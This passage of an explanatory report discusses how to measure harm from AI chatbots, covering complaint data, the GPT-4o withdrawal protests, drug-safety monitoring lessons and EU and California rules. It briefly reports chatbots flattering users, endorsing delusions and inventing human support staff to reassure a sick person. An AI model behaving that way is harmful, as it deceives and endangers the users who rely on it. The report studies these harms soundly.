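| Users | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Rate of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| People harmed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of them who complain | 5% | 5% |
| Complaints | 50 | 100 |

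Complaints about a chatbot can double even as each user becomes half as likely to be harmed, if the number of users quadruples. The total still matters to a hospital deciding how many psychiatrists to hire, because twice as many people are harmed. But someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the rate of harm per user, which we can't calculate without knowing how many people use it.

Total users may be the wrong denominator for complaints about dependence. If only 2% of users treat the chatbot as a companion, and only they risk becoming dependent on it, the right denominator for the second year is 80,000. Complaints could rise because more people use the chatbot for company, even if total use stays flat.

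The example also assumes that the same share of harmed people complain each year. If news coverage raised that share from 5% to 10%, there would be 200 complaints in the second year, four times as many as in the first.

### How publicity brings out reports

In September 2016, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fined Wells Fargo $100 million because employees had opened accounts in customers' names without permission. A blog post by austinbrian, *CFPB enforcement actions spike consumer complaints, but changes aren't permanent*, shows that customers were then about twice as likely to complain each day, for a while. Employees had been opening the accounts for years, so the jump mostly reflects when customers heard about them. The extra complaints may still be true, since some people probably checked their statements for the first time and found an account they had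 never asked for.

News coverage of AI has concentrated on the most extreme harms. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health collapsed around the time they were using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 were about a suicide. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles and a police or medical document in one. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation.

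Lawsuits seem to drive much of this coverage. Hudon suggests that they give journalists a ready-made story, named people and documents to quote. Articles may lead other families to recognise what happened to a relative and call a lawyer, which would produce more lawsuits and articles. The number of known cases could then grow quickly even if chatbots were becoming safer. The review can't show how strong this effect is, because it didn't measure how many people reported harm before and after a story appeared.

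Some of the review's figures also need careful reading. It reports that 93% of articles mentioned a lawsuit, but that is 42 of the 45 articles for which this information was recorded. If the other 26 mentioned none, the share of all 71 articles is 59%. "Suicide" was one of the search terms, which helps explain why suicides dominate. The abstract refers to 61 "cases" when there were only 36, so a death that several newspapers covered counts several times. Although the search went back to November 2022, every article dates from the four months after mid-September 2025. That could reflect a surge in coverage, or it could be because the review screened only the first 100 results for each query and Google News tends to favour recent stories.

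### Harmed users who have no complaint

Complaints can miss harms that users don't notice. Unlike a bank customer who finds a false charge, someone a chatbot has flattered or misinformed may not know that anything is wrong. The woman whose chatbot wrongly told her not to worry about her racing heart is grateful for the advice, and the Turkish students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less.

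In more serious cases, people can enjoy what is harming them. "I got dopamine from every prompt," one user told Michigan Public (2026), which reported on the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes Brooks, an early member of the group. He stopped eating, his work suffered and he saw less of his sons, while the AI assured him that he was on the verge of greatness. He contacted the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police only to warn them of a danger he believed he had discovered, so a count of complaints about chatbots at that point would not have included him.

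People like Brooks may complain once they realise what has happened, which could be months later or never. Until then, reports have to come from people around them, like the mother in Utah. Many of the Human Line's members are friends or relatives of the person affected. People who live alone are less likely to have anyone who notices, and may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company.

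Complaints about a chatbot can fall without any fall in harm if fewer of the harmed users realise they were harmed. Suppose 1,000 users come to harm each year, half of them realise it, and one in ten of those complains. The company receives 50 complaints. If it makes the chatbot so reassuring that only a tenth of harmed users realise it, complaints fall by 80%, to 10, although 1,000 users are still harmed.

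### The protests over GPT-4o

People can also complain when a company takes away something that may have been harming them. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

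On one reading, users had lost something valuable. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, including one from a creative professional who called its loss "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. Many users also resented losing the choice of which model to use. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and argues that a newer model doesn't necessarily replace what people valued in the old one.

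The protests can also be read as a sign of dependence. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and had already withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model which responds skilfully to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The paper also tested the protesters' claim that later models had lost their empathy and, as its title indicates, did not find that empathy had changed. This is some evidence against the idea that the new models were worse company. But people can miss a familiar model without depending on it, even if its replacement is equally empathetic.

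The posts can't show which reading is right. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" after the change, but early distress fits both readings, as it does when companies withdraw AI companions. The protesters may also be unusual. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, fewer than one per million weekly ChatGPT users. Neither Lai nor Wu measured how the protesters fared afterwards.

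To find out, researchers would need to have surveyed GPT-4o's users before it disappeared and then followed them for several months. The two readings differ about how users would be doing by then:

| | If GPT-4o was good for them | If they were dependent on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mood and loneliness after six months | Still worse than before, unless they found a good substitute | As good as before, or better |
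| Time with other people | Unchanged or lower | Higher |
| Work, for those who relied on it | Slower or worse | Little changed |

Asking people whether they wanted GPT-4o back would not be enough, because the Facebook experiment showed that people can want to return to something that slightly lowered their wellbeing. Losing GPT-4o could also have hurt some people and helped others. For example, a translator who had spent a year refining her prompts may have lost income, while a lonely student may have started seeing his friends again. Researchers would therefore need to report results separately for people who used GPT-4o for work and those who used it for company.

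Researchers would also need a comparison group. OpenAI created a rough one when it restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If, relative to each group's starting point, free users' wellbeing had first fallen below paying users' and then risen above it, that would suggest users had been dependent on the model. But paying users may have been more attached to begin with, and some free users probably started paying to get the model back. Withdrawing GPT-4o from different users on randomly chosen dates could have avoided both problems.

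### What complaints find first

Despite these weaknesses, complaints can reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for. A researcher testing ChatGPT might check whether it gives safe medical advice, but probably wouldn't check whether it invents human support staff and tells a sick person to rest while the staff deal with her problem. One complaint can raise that possibility, and a chat log can confirm that it happened. Researchers can then test how often models do it, or add a question about it to a survey.

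Complaints are also fast. The GPT-4o protests changed OpenAI's policy within days, whereas a four-week trial takes months to plan, run and analyse. Complaints can include details that a rating scale leaves out, such as what the chatbot said and what the user believed and did next.

### When complaints predicted misconduct by banks

Complaints can do more than raise questions only if they closely match harm that someone else has confirmed. The best evidence on this match comes from the CFPB, which has collected complaints about financial companies since 2011 and published a database of them since 2012. *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh) explains that before publishing a complaint, the agency confirms that the person is a customer of the company and merges duplicates.

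In an earlier version of the same paper, Dou and Roh (2021) examined mortgage complaints that the CFPB made public in March 2013. Banks with more complaints for their size faced more CFPB enforcement actions over the next five years and paid larger settlements. They also had lower customer satisfaction scores from Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests and rates products.

The link between complaints and enforcement is partly circular, because the CFPB uses complaints to decide which companies to investigate. If two banks behaved equally badly, the one with more complaints would be more likely to get caught. The satisfaction scores don't have this problem, since Consumer Reports collects them separately. But they would be a weaker check for AI, because users harmed by a chatbot may still be satisfied with it.

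Customers also seem to have found the complaints informative. After publication, a bank with one standard deviation more complaints in a county received about 10.5% fewer mortgage applications there. In *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) found that banks with complaints lost uninsured deposits, whose owners have the most reason to watch for trouble because they aren't guaranteed to get their money back if the bank fails.

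The text of complaints could also help a regulator decide which ones to read first. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) trained a model to predict from the text which complaints would end with the company paying the customer. Given one complaint that led to a payment and one that didn't, the model would rank the first as more likely to lead to a payment 78% of the time (an AUC of 0.78), compared with 50% for guessing. A payment isn't proof of misconduct, since a company may pay to keep a customer happy.

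Mortgage complaints are better evidence than complaints about chatbots. The harm is usually lost money, which customers can see on a statement. They know which bank is responsible, and the bank normally has to reply within 15 days. Researchers can also divide complaints by the number of mortgages each bank issued. Complaints about AI subscriptions share most of these features, but complaints about bad advice, lost skills or loneliness share almost none. If one AI company drew far more billing complaints per subscriber than its rivals, that would be a good reason to investigate it.

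Even the CFPB's complaint figures have become harder to interpret. Complaints rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers, and is changing how people file complaints. A drop next year may reflect the new process more than better treatment of customers.

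In August 2026 the agency also announced that it would stop publishing what customers write, which it called a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". That description is fair, but Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using complaints to uncover wider problems, which doesn't require a representative sample. The CFPB has also almost entirely stopped suing companies, according to a Guardian analysis cited in Common Dreams' *Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies* (2026). Anyone who repeated Dou and Roh's test with recent complaints would therefore find few enforcement actions to compare them with, even if every complaint were justified.

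### What a low count means

A low complaint count is some evidence against harms that are common, obvious and easy to blame on the company. If OpenAI had overcharged a million American ChatGPT users in a year and one in 1,000 had complained to the FTC, the agency would have received about 1,000 complaints about overcharging. It received 93 on all subjects, so overcharging on that scale probably didn't happen, unless people complained only to OpenAI or their bank.

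The same reasoning fails for harms that people don't notice. If a million students learned less because of ChatGPT, the FTC might not hear from any of them. A fall in complaints is also ambiguous unless use, publicity and the way people file complaints have stayed about the same, and harmed users are still as likely to realise they were harmed.

A lack of complaints does not show that people benefit. Very few people may complain about a chatbot that does nothing useful, because they stop using it instead. Even a chatbot that helps millions will receive some complaints from the minority it serves badly.

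## What does the monitoring of medicines after approval teach?

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete complaints for more than sixty years. They still collect complaints, but they also search medical records, compare the same patients at different times, and require companies to run further trials. Several of these methods could also be used for AI. In one case, the right study of a medicine came years too late, and the delay did harm.

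### What trials before approval miss

A company must test a new medicine on people before selling it, but Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, point out that these studies generally have no more than 3,000 participants. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one person in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance of seeing even one case is

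1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%,

and doctors would probably put a single case down to bad luck. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, doctors in Boston studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer that is very rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the hormone while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer.

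Trials also tend to leave out very old people, people with several illnesses and people who take other medicines. The hay fever drug terfenadine was safe for most users, but it could cause a fatal heart rhythm in those who also took certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs, because those drugs stopped the liver from breaking it down. Similarly, a four-week chatbot trial with a thousand healthy adults could easily miss a harm that affects only people on the verge of psychosis, or one that takes two years to develop.

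Governments began to look for such harms systematically because of thalidomide. A West German company started selling this sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, although nobody had properly tested whether it could harm a fetus. It left more than 10,000 children with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the injuries to the drug in 1961, largely because such injuries were otherwise extremely rare. If thalidomide had instead caused a modest rise in premature births, it might have stayed on sale for much longer.

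Britain had no central place for doctors to report suspected harm from drugs until it introduced the Yellow Card scheme in 1964. A doctor could fill in a yellow card and post it without having to prove that the drug had caused the harm. Patients can now report too. These are called *spontaneous reports* because each one depends on somebody deciding to send it.

### How many reactions go unreported

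*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 100 reports to a regulator would correspond to between about 560 and 5,000 people who had the reaction.

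Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin blisters and peels away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases. In an Australian hospital, however, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary this much, multiplying every count by the same correction factor would give badly wrong estimates.

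*Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Yellow Card reports with British hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of recorded admissions. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records missed cases too, so researchers can't treat them as a complete count.

Doctors' knowledge and attitudes are strongly related to whether they report adverse drug reactions, according to an earlier review that García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) set out to update in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. Many patients don't know that they can report reactions, or are confused about how, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's coverage of a review of 21 studies. Companies must also report reactions, but *Why are there deadly drugs?*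 refers to documented cases in which they disguised the nature of the reactions.

Doctors and pharmacists are trained to notice adverse reactions to medicines, and they have standard forms and a well-known place to send them, yet most reactions still go unreported. When a chatbot harms someone, there is usually no doctor or pharmacist involved who might make the connection, so AI companies and regulators will probably hear about an even smaller share of harms.

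### From reports to a signal

Regulators can learn something from reports even when they don't know how many people took a drug. They check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is

*PRR = share of the drug's reports that name the event ÷ share of other drugs' reports that name it.*

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 30 name a seizure, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, of which 1,000 name a seizure:

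| | Reports naming a seizure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 3% / 1% = 3. British regulators have used a rule of thumb to look more closely when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic, which measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance, is about 39 here.

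This is a *signal*, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the drug triples the risk of seizures. Both shares are percentages of reports, not of patients, so the 30 reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. The ratio can also change while the risk of a seizure stays the same. If the company changes the pill's coating and 500 reports of nausea disappear, seizures make up 30 of the remaining 500 reports, or 6%, and the ratio doubles to 6. News coverage of seizures could also raise the ratio.

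A consumer agency could calculate the same ratio from complaints about AI. If 6% of complaints about one companion app mentioned self-harm, compared with 2% for similar apps, the agency would have reason to investigate even if no company had published its number of users. The choice of comparison matters, because a companion app will look worse than a coding tool if more of its users are lonely to begin with. A signal would also be hard to find in a set as small as the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received in about a year.

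### Searching millions of health records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also looks for harm that nobody has reported. Its Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 law, draws on the records of insurers and health systems. Each organisation keeps its own records but converts them to a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it and return summary results. Because the records show how many people took each drug, which spontaneous reports do not, the FDA can compare, for example, the rate of strokes among users of two drugs.

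An early test concerned dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. After the FDA approved it in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. But records in Sentinel's pilot version showed no more bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, which had been the usual treatment for decades. Doctors were probably more likely to report bleeding from an unfamiliar drug than from one they already knew to cause it.

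That first check did not adjust for most differences between the patients. A later FDA study compared about 134,000 older patients more carefully. Those on dabigatran had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain, but more bleeding in the stomach and bowels. The alarm had been exaggerated, and the initial reassurance was incomplete. A large database doesn't remove confounding, as the contradictory research on hormone replacement therapy showed.

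*Self-controlled studies* deal with part of this problem by comparing people with themselves. Suppose 100 people broke a hip during a year in which each took a sleeping pill for 30 days. If the pill made no difference, about 100 × 30 / 365 ≈ 8 of the fractures would have happened on those days. If 20 did, the rate while taking the pill was

(20 / 30) ÷ (80 / 335) ≈ 2.8

times the rate during the rest of the year. Anything about a person that stays the same all year, such as her genes or education, can't explain the difference.

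Researchers used this approach, among others, to study RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. In trials before its approval in 1998, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 infants given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By July 1999, 15 spontaneous reports had led health officials to suspend vaccination. Later studies found that blockages clustered in the two weeks after the first dose and estimated roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants. The company withdrew the vaccine within 14 months of its approval.

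This method suits sudden injuries that follow a brief exposure. With chatbots, it might show whether psychiatric emergencies cluster in weeks of heavy use, though reverse causation would remain a problem. It would be little help in detecting a gradual loss of skills or friends, because the harm would not be concentrated in particular weeks.

### Trials that regulators order

When records can't settle a question, the FDA can order a company to run a randomised trial after approval, as it did with long-acting asthma inhalers. In an earlier trial of one such drug, 13 of about 13,000 patients who took it died of asthma, compared with 3 of about 13,000 on a placebo. It was still unclear whether the drugs were safe when patients took them with an inhaled steroid, as doctors recommended.

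In 2011, the FDA ordered the manufacturers to test whether adding the drug to a steroid increased serious asthma events. Their trials included about 36,000 teenagers and adults and found no significant increase. In 2017, the FDA removed its strongest warning from the combined inhalers. The trials took six years, but without them, patients might still be avoiding a useful treatment because of a danger that applied to taking the drug without a steroid.

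### Five years of rofecoxib

The hardest test of this system was rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. It relieved arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older drugs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib |
| November 2000 | Merck's VIGOR trial appears in a medical journal |
| February 2001 | The FDA's outside advisers discuss the risk to the heart |
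| April 2002 | Merck adds information about this risk to the drug's label |
| September 2004 | A second trial, APPROVe, stops early, and Merck withdraws the drug |

The VIGOR trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to the painkiller rofecoxib or an older one, naproxen. Rofecoxib more than halved serious stomach problems, from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patients per year. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The published article included only 17 of the 20, and the journal's editors later issued an expression of concern.

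Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that rofecoxib had not caused any. The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. However, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference between the two groups, far more than aspirin prevents.

The APPROVe trial tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It randomly assigned about 2,600 people who had already had such growths to rofecoxib or a placebo. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients per year.

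David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from relative risks and the number of prescriptions, so the true number could be outside this range, but even a much lower number would be a disaster.

Spontaneous reports were unlikely to expose the drug's heart attack risk. Thalidomide caused an injury that doctors had hardly ever seen, whereas older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway. At the rates in APPROVe, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug for a year would see 50 × 0.0072 = 0.36 extra events, which is too few to notice. Likewise, a teacher is unlikely to notice if AI has lowered her students' exam results by a few per cent, and a lonely person can't tell whether she would have been a little less lonely without a chatbot.

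Randomised evidence existed much earlier. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials of rofecoxib and calculated that, by the end of 2000, patients taking it had had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Much of this evidence came from VIGOR, so it did not fully rule out Merck's explanation. A large trial designed to measure heart attacks could have tested that explanation, but nobody completed one, and the answer came instead from a study of bowel growths.

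The FDA also had little power to speed things up. It could not order such a trial for a drug already on the market, and it had to negotiate the wording of the label with Merck. The 2007 law that led to Sentinel also let the FDA require new studies and label changes.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

Rofecoxib relieved pain and was easier on the stomach, as intended, but it harmed people in another way. More troubling, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a treatment can improve the measurement doctors rely on and still kill people.

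People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these extra beats very well, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients only if the drugs had already suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned them to continue treatment or take a placebo.

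After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The safety board had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. The drugs made patients' heart recordings look better but apparently triggered lethal rhythms in hearts that were already damaged.

Extra heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint for death, and they did predict it. But a surrogate is reliable only if it captures all the important ways a treatment affects the outcome, and this one missed the most important. Deaths caused by the treatment were also hard to notice in ordinary practice, because doctors expect some patients to die after a heart attack.

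Other surrogates have helped patients. Drugs that reduce the amount of HIV in the blood do keep people alive, and relying on that measurement got treatments to patients sooner. Researchers could trust it because, in trials of several different drugs, patients' health had improved as the amount of virus fell.

Nobody has comparable evidence for the surrogates that AI companies use, such as user ratings or behaviour scores from transcripts. Some trials give reason for caution. For example, the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot got much better marks in practice but worse marks in the exam. To validate a behaviour score as a surrogate for loneliness, researchers would need to run several randomised trials of different chatbots and measure both the score and loneliness in each.

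### How far do chatbots resemble medicines?

Someone investigating a drug can usually establish its name, dose and batch number, but a chatbot's user often can't say exactly which product she used. The reply depends on the model, the company's hidden instructions and the information the chatbot has stored about her, and the company can change any of these overnight. Two people using the same app on the same day may be in different groups of an experiment.

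But the company's logs can be far more precise than a prescription record, which doesn't show whether the patient swallowed the pill. Doctors sometimes test whether a drug caused a problem by stopping it and, if it is safe, giving it again. Balendran and colleagues suggest a similar method for AI, in which investigators reproduce an error and then test each part of the system to find its source. For example, they could send the same messages to a model a thousand times and count how often it endorsed a delusion. The results would be strong evidence about the model, but not about how the delusion affected the user. The test would also only work if the company had kept the old version of the model.

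The next difficulty is deciding what counts as an adverse event. Regulators sort drug reactions with a standard dictionary called MedDRA, so hospitals in different countries can use the same term for a seizure. AI researchers could borrow its terms for suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions, but dependence on a chatbot and the loss of a skill have no agreed definitions, so two hospitals could count the same patient differently. The teams in Denmark and Tennessee that searched psychiatric records for harm from chatbots used different criteria, which makes their totals hard to compare.

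Sales and prescription data show at least roughly how many people take a drug, and insurance records often show their ages and illnesses. An AI company's total number of users doesn't show how many teenagers use its chatbot for companionship for more than an hour a day. The company could estimate this from its logs, but no insurer or health authority has a record of it.

Drug companies must give regulators their trial results and, in the United States, report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. AI companies decide for themselves whether to publish most of their experiments on users. Governments can force some disclosure, as the FTC did in September 2025 when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

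The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is the case with ChatGPT. The office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep data. But the office may use what it collects only for the Act's purposes, so it could not simply pass chat logs to epidemiologists studying loneliness.

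The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved outside researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it, or the service it belongs to, as very large. Even then, the researchers would get data about how people use the chatbot and would still have to find out how those people were doing.

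Medicines and AI differ most in regulators' power to order studies. The FDA can order a drug company to run a trial with 10,000 patients by a set deadline. No regulator appears to have an equivalent power to make OpenAI measure whether using ChatGPT for a year leaves people healthier or lonelier. This is unfortunate because OpenAI can randomly assign its existing users, so it could run such a trial more easily than most drug companies could.

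Companies can also withdraw AI much faster than medicines. Balendran and colleagues report that drug makers and regulators recall more than 1,300 drugs a year on average, but some recalled pills will remain in people's homes. OpenAI can withdraw a model from every user within hours. Releasing AI before all the evidence is in is therefore less dangerous than releasing a medicine early, as long as someone is collecting evidence that would show whether to withdraw it.

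### Medicines have already shown a benefit

All these monitoring methods are designed mainly to detect harm. This makes sense for medicines, because companies have to show a benefit before approval. Since 1962, when Congress reacted to thalidomide, American law has required substantial evidence that a drug works.

Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, shows why that evidence matters. In the 1970s, companies withdrew it or restricted its use in several countries after it destroyed some patients' white blood cells and they died of infections. Without good evidence of a special benefit, companies would have abandoned it. But in a 1988 trial with patients whom other drugs had failed to help, 30% improved on clozapine, compared with 4% on an older drug. The FDA approved it for such patients the following year and required regular blood tests. Doctors could weigh a risk of the blood disorder of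 about one in a hundred against a benefit of known size.

General-purpose assistants have passed no such trial. If a perfect monitoring system detected that a chatbot worsened psychosis in one user in 10,000, a regulator would still not know what the other 9,999 had gained. The harm might be acceptable if millions of people got useful medical advice, or those other users might also have suffered smaller harms to their sleep and friendships. Even if the system detected no harm, the chatbot might still be useless.

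One could object that testing AI in this way is impossible. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, but people use the same AI assistant for many purposes, such as filing tax returns, coping with heartbreak and learning fractions. Models also change so fast that a two-year trial might finish after the model it tested had been replaced. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for only 451 days.

These are good arguments against requiring a separate trial for every use of every model, but weaker ones against testing the most common or most dangerous uses after release. Researchers learned about a whole class of drugs from the asthma trials, and they could similarly learn something about later models from a trial of daily companionship with a chatbot, if those models behaved in much the same way. They could check this by running the later models on the same conversations.

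Some specialised AI systems have been tested in trials like those for medicines. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening and the Kenyan trial of AI in clinics both measured patients' health, though neither showed a clear improvement. Monitoring could then check whether the AI performs as well in other hospitals and after updates.

### Proposals to monitor AI like a drug

In 2021, Peter Embi proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues describe what it might involve. After approval, hospitals would test an AI system on data from later dates, other institutions and different kinds of clinic. Patients, staff and developers could all report an "adverse AI-system reaction", and their reports would include the software version and the events that led to the error. Existing AI incident databases are not designed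 for such medical detail.

The proposal also covers how staff work with the AI. Balendran and colleagues cite a study in Thai clinics that examined how software for detecting eye disease affected patients and the decisions nurses made, which a laboratory accuracy score would not have shown.

Under the proposal, each AI system would come with a document for doctors and a simpler one for patients, like the leaflet in a box of pills. In drug leaflets, a "very common" side effect is one that affects at least 1 in 10 patients, and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. A hospital that runs every scan through the same software could use these categories for missed tumours. OpenAI could not yet do the same for delusions among ChatGPT users, because nobody knows how many users develop them as a result of using the chatbot.

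Balendran and colleagues say much less about measuring benefit. They propose asking staff and patients about "perceived benefits", but patients can perceive a benefit that isn't there, as many did with encainide and flecainide.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes a cheaper approach. It would limit extra monitoring to medical AI that can give different outputs for the same input and could seriously hurt patients. Manufacturers would periodically rerun the tests from before approval, less often if the results stayed stable. For AI whose design makes it unpredictable, hospitals would pool summary data on errors and bad outcomes in a registry that builds on Sentinel.

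Rerunning old tests is a sensible way to catch software that has changed, but it can't detect a harm that the tests missed the first time. The registry could detect such a harm, but it would be voluntary, and the hospitals with the most errors may be the least willing to join. The Paragon Health Institute expects that fear of lawsuits would persuade companies to take part, but the same fear could make them reluctant to record their own failures.

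### What the law requires now

In the United States, the FDA regulates AI as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most of these devices reach the market after their makers show that they are about as safe and effective as an existing one, which often doesn't require a trial that measures patients' health. Balendran and colleagues report that many have not been validated at more than one site. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Under a provision called Section 522, the FDA can also order them to collect data after release, but only for certain devices, such as those whose failure could cause serious harm. According to the Paragon Health Institute, the agency has said its authority is limited and it lacks the resources to expand this work much.

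A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside these rules because its maker doesn't sell it as a medical device. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her racing heart may use it exactly as she would a regulated symptom checker, but whether the rules apply depends mainly on the use the company intends.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI to do something similar to drug monitoring. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as people use it. The data must allow them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, but a provider could fully comply without learning whether the system made anyone better off.

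Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also investigate the incident, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This last rule could help with the problem of AI versions being changed or replaced before anyone can study them.

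The duty to report depends on a causal link between the AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That works for harms like thalidomide's, where each case is visibly unusual. But a provider could in good faith fail to report a harm like rofecoxib's, because no single case would suggest that the product caused it.

These duties will have little practical effect for some time. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists them as applying to some regulated products since August 2026. But the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), which covered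 the proposal for the law, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, so nobody has to comply yet. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* also gives the later dates for incident reporting.

Even after those dates, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt until their providers significantly change the design. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. It issued draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in mid-2026.

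A chatbot that people use for company or everyday questions isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Its developer may still have to report serious incidents under separate rules that already apply to the most capable general-purpose models. It is uncertain how much these rules cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

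A California law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the office will publish the data.

This will give outsiders regular figures on a serious problem, but a count of the chatbot's referrals won't show whether they helped. An operator could report a low number because few of its users were suicidal or because its software failed to recognise most of those who were. The law doesn't require operators to find out whether the people they referred called the crisis service, or how they were doing a month later.

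## What happens when companies are judged by an indicator?

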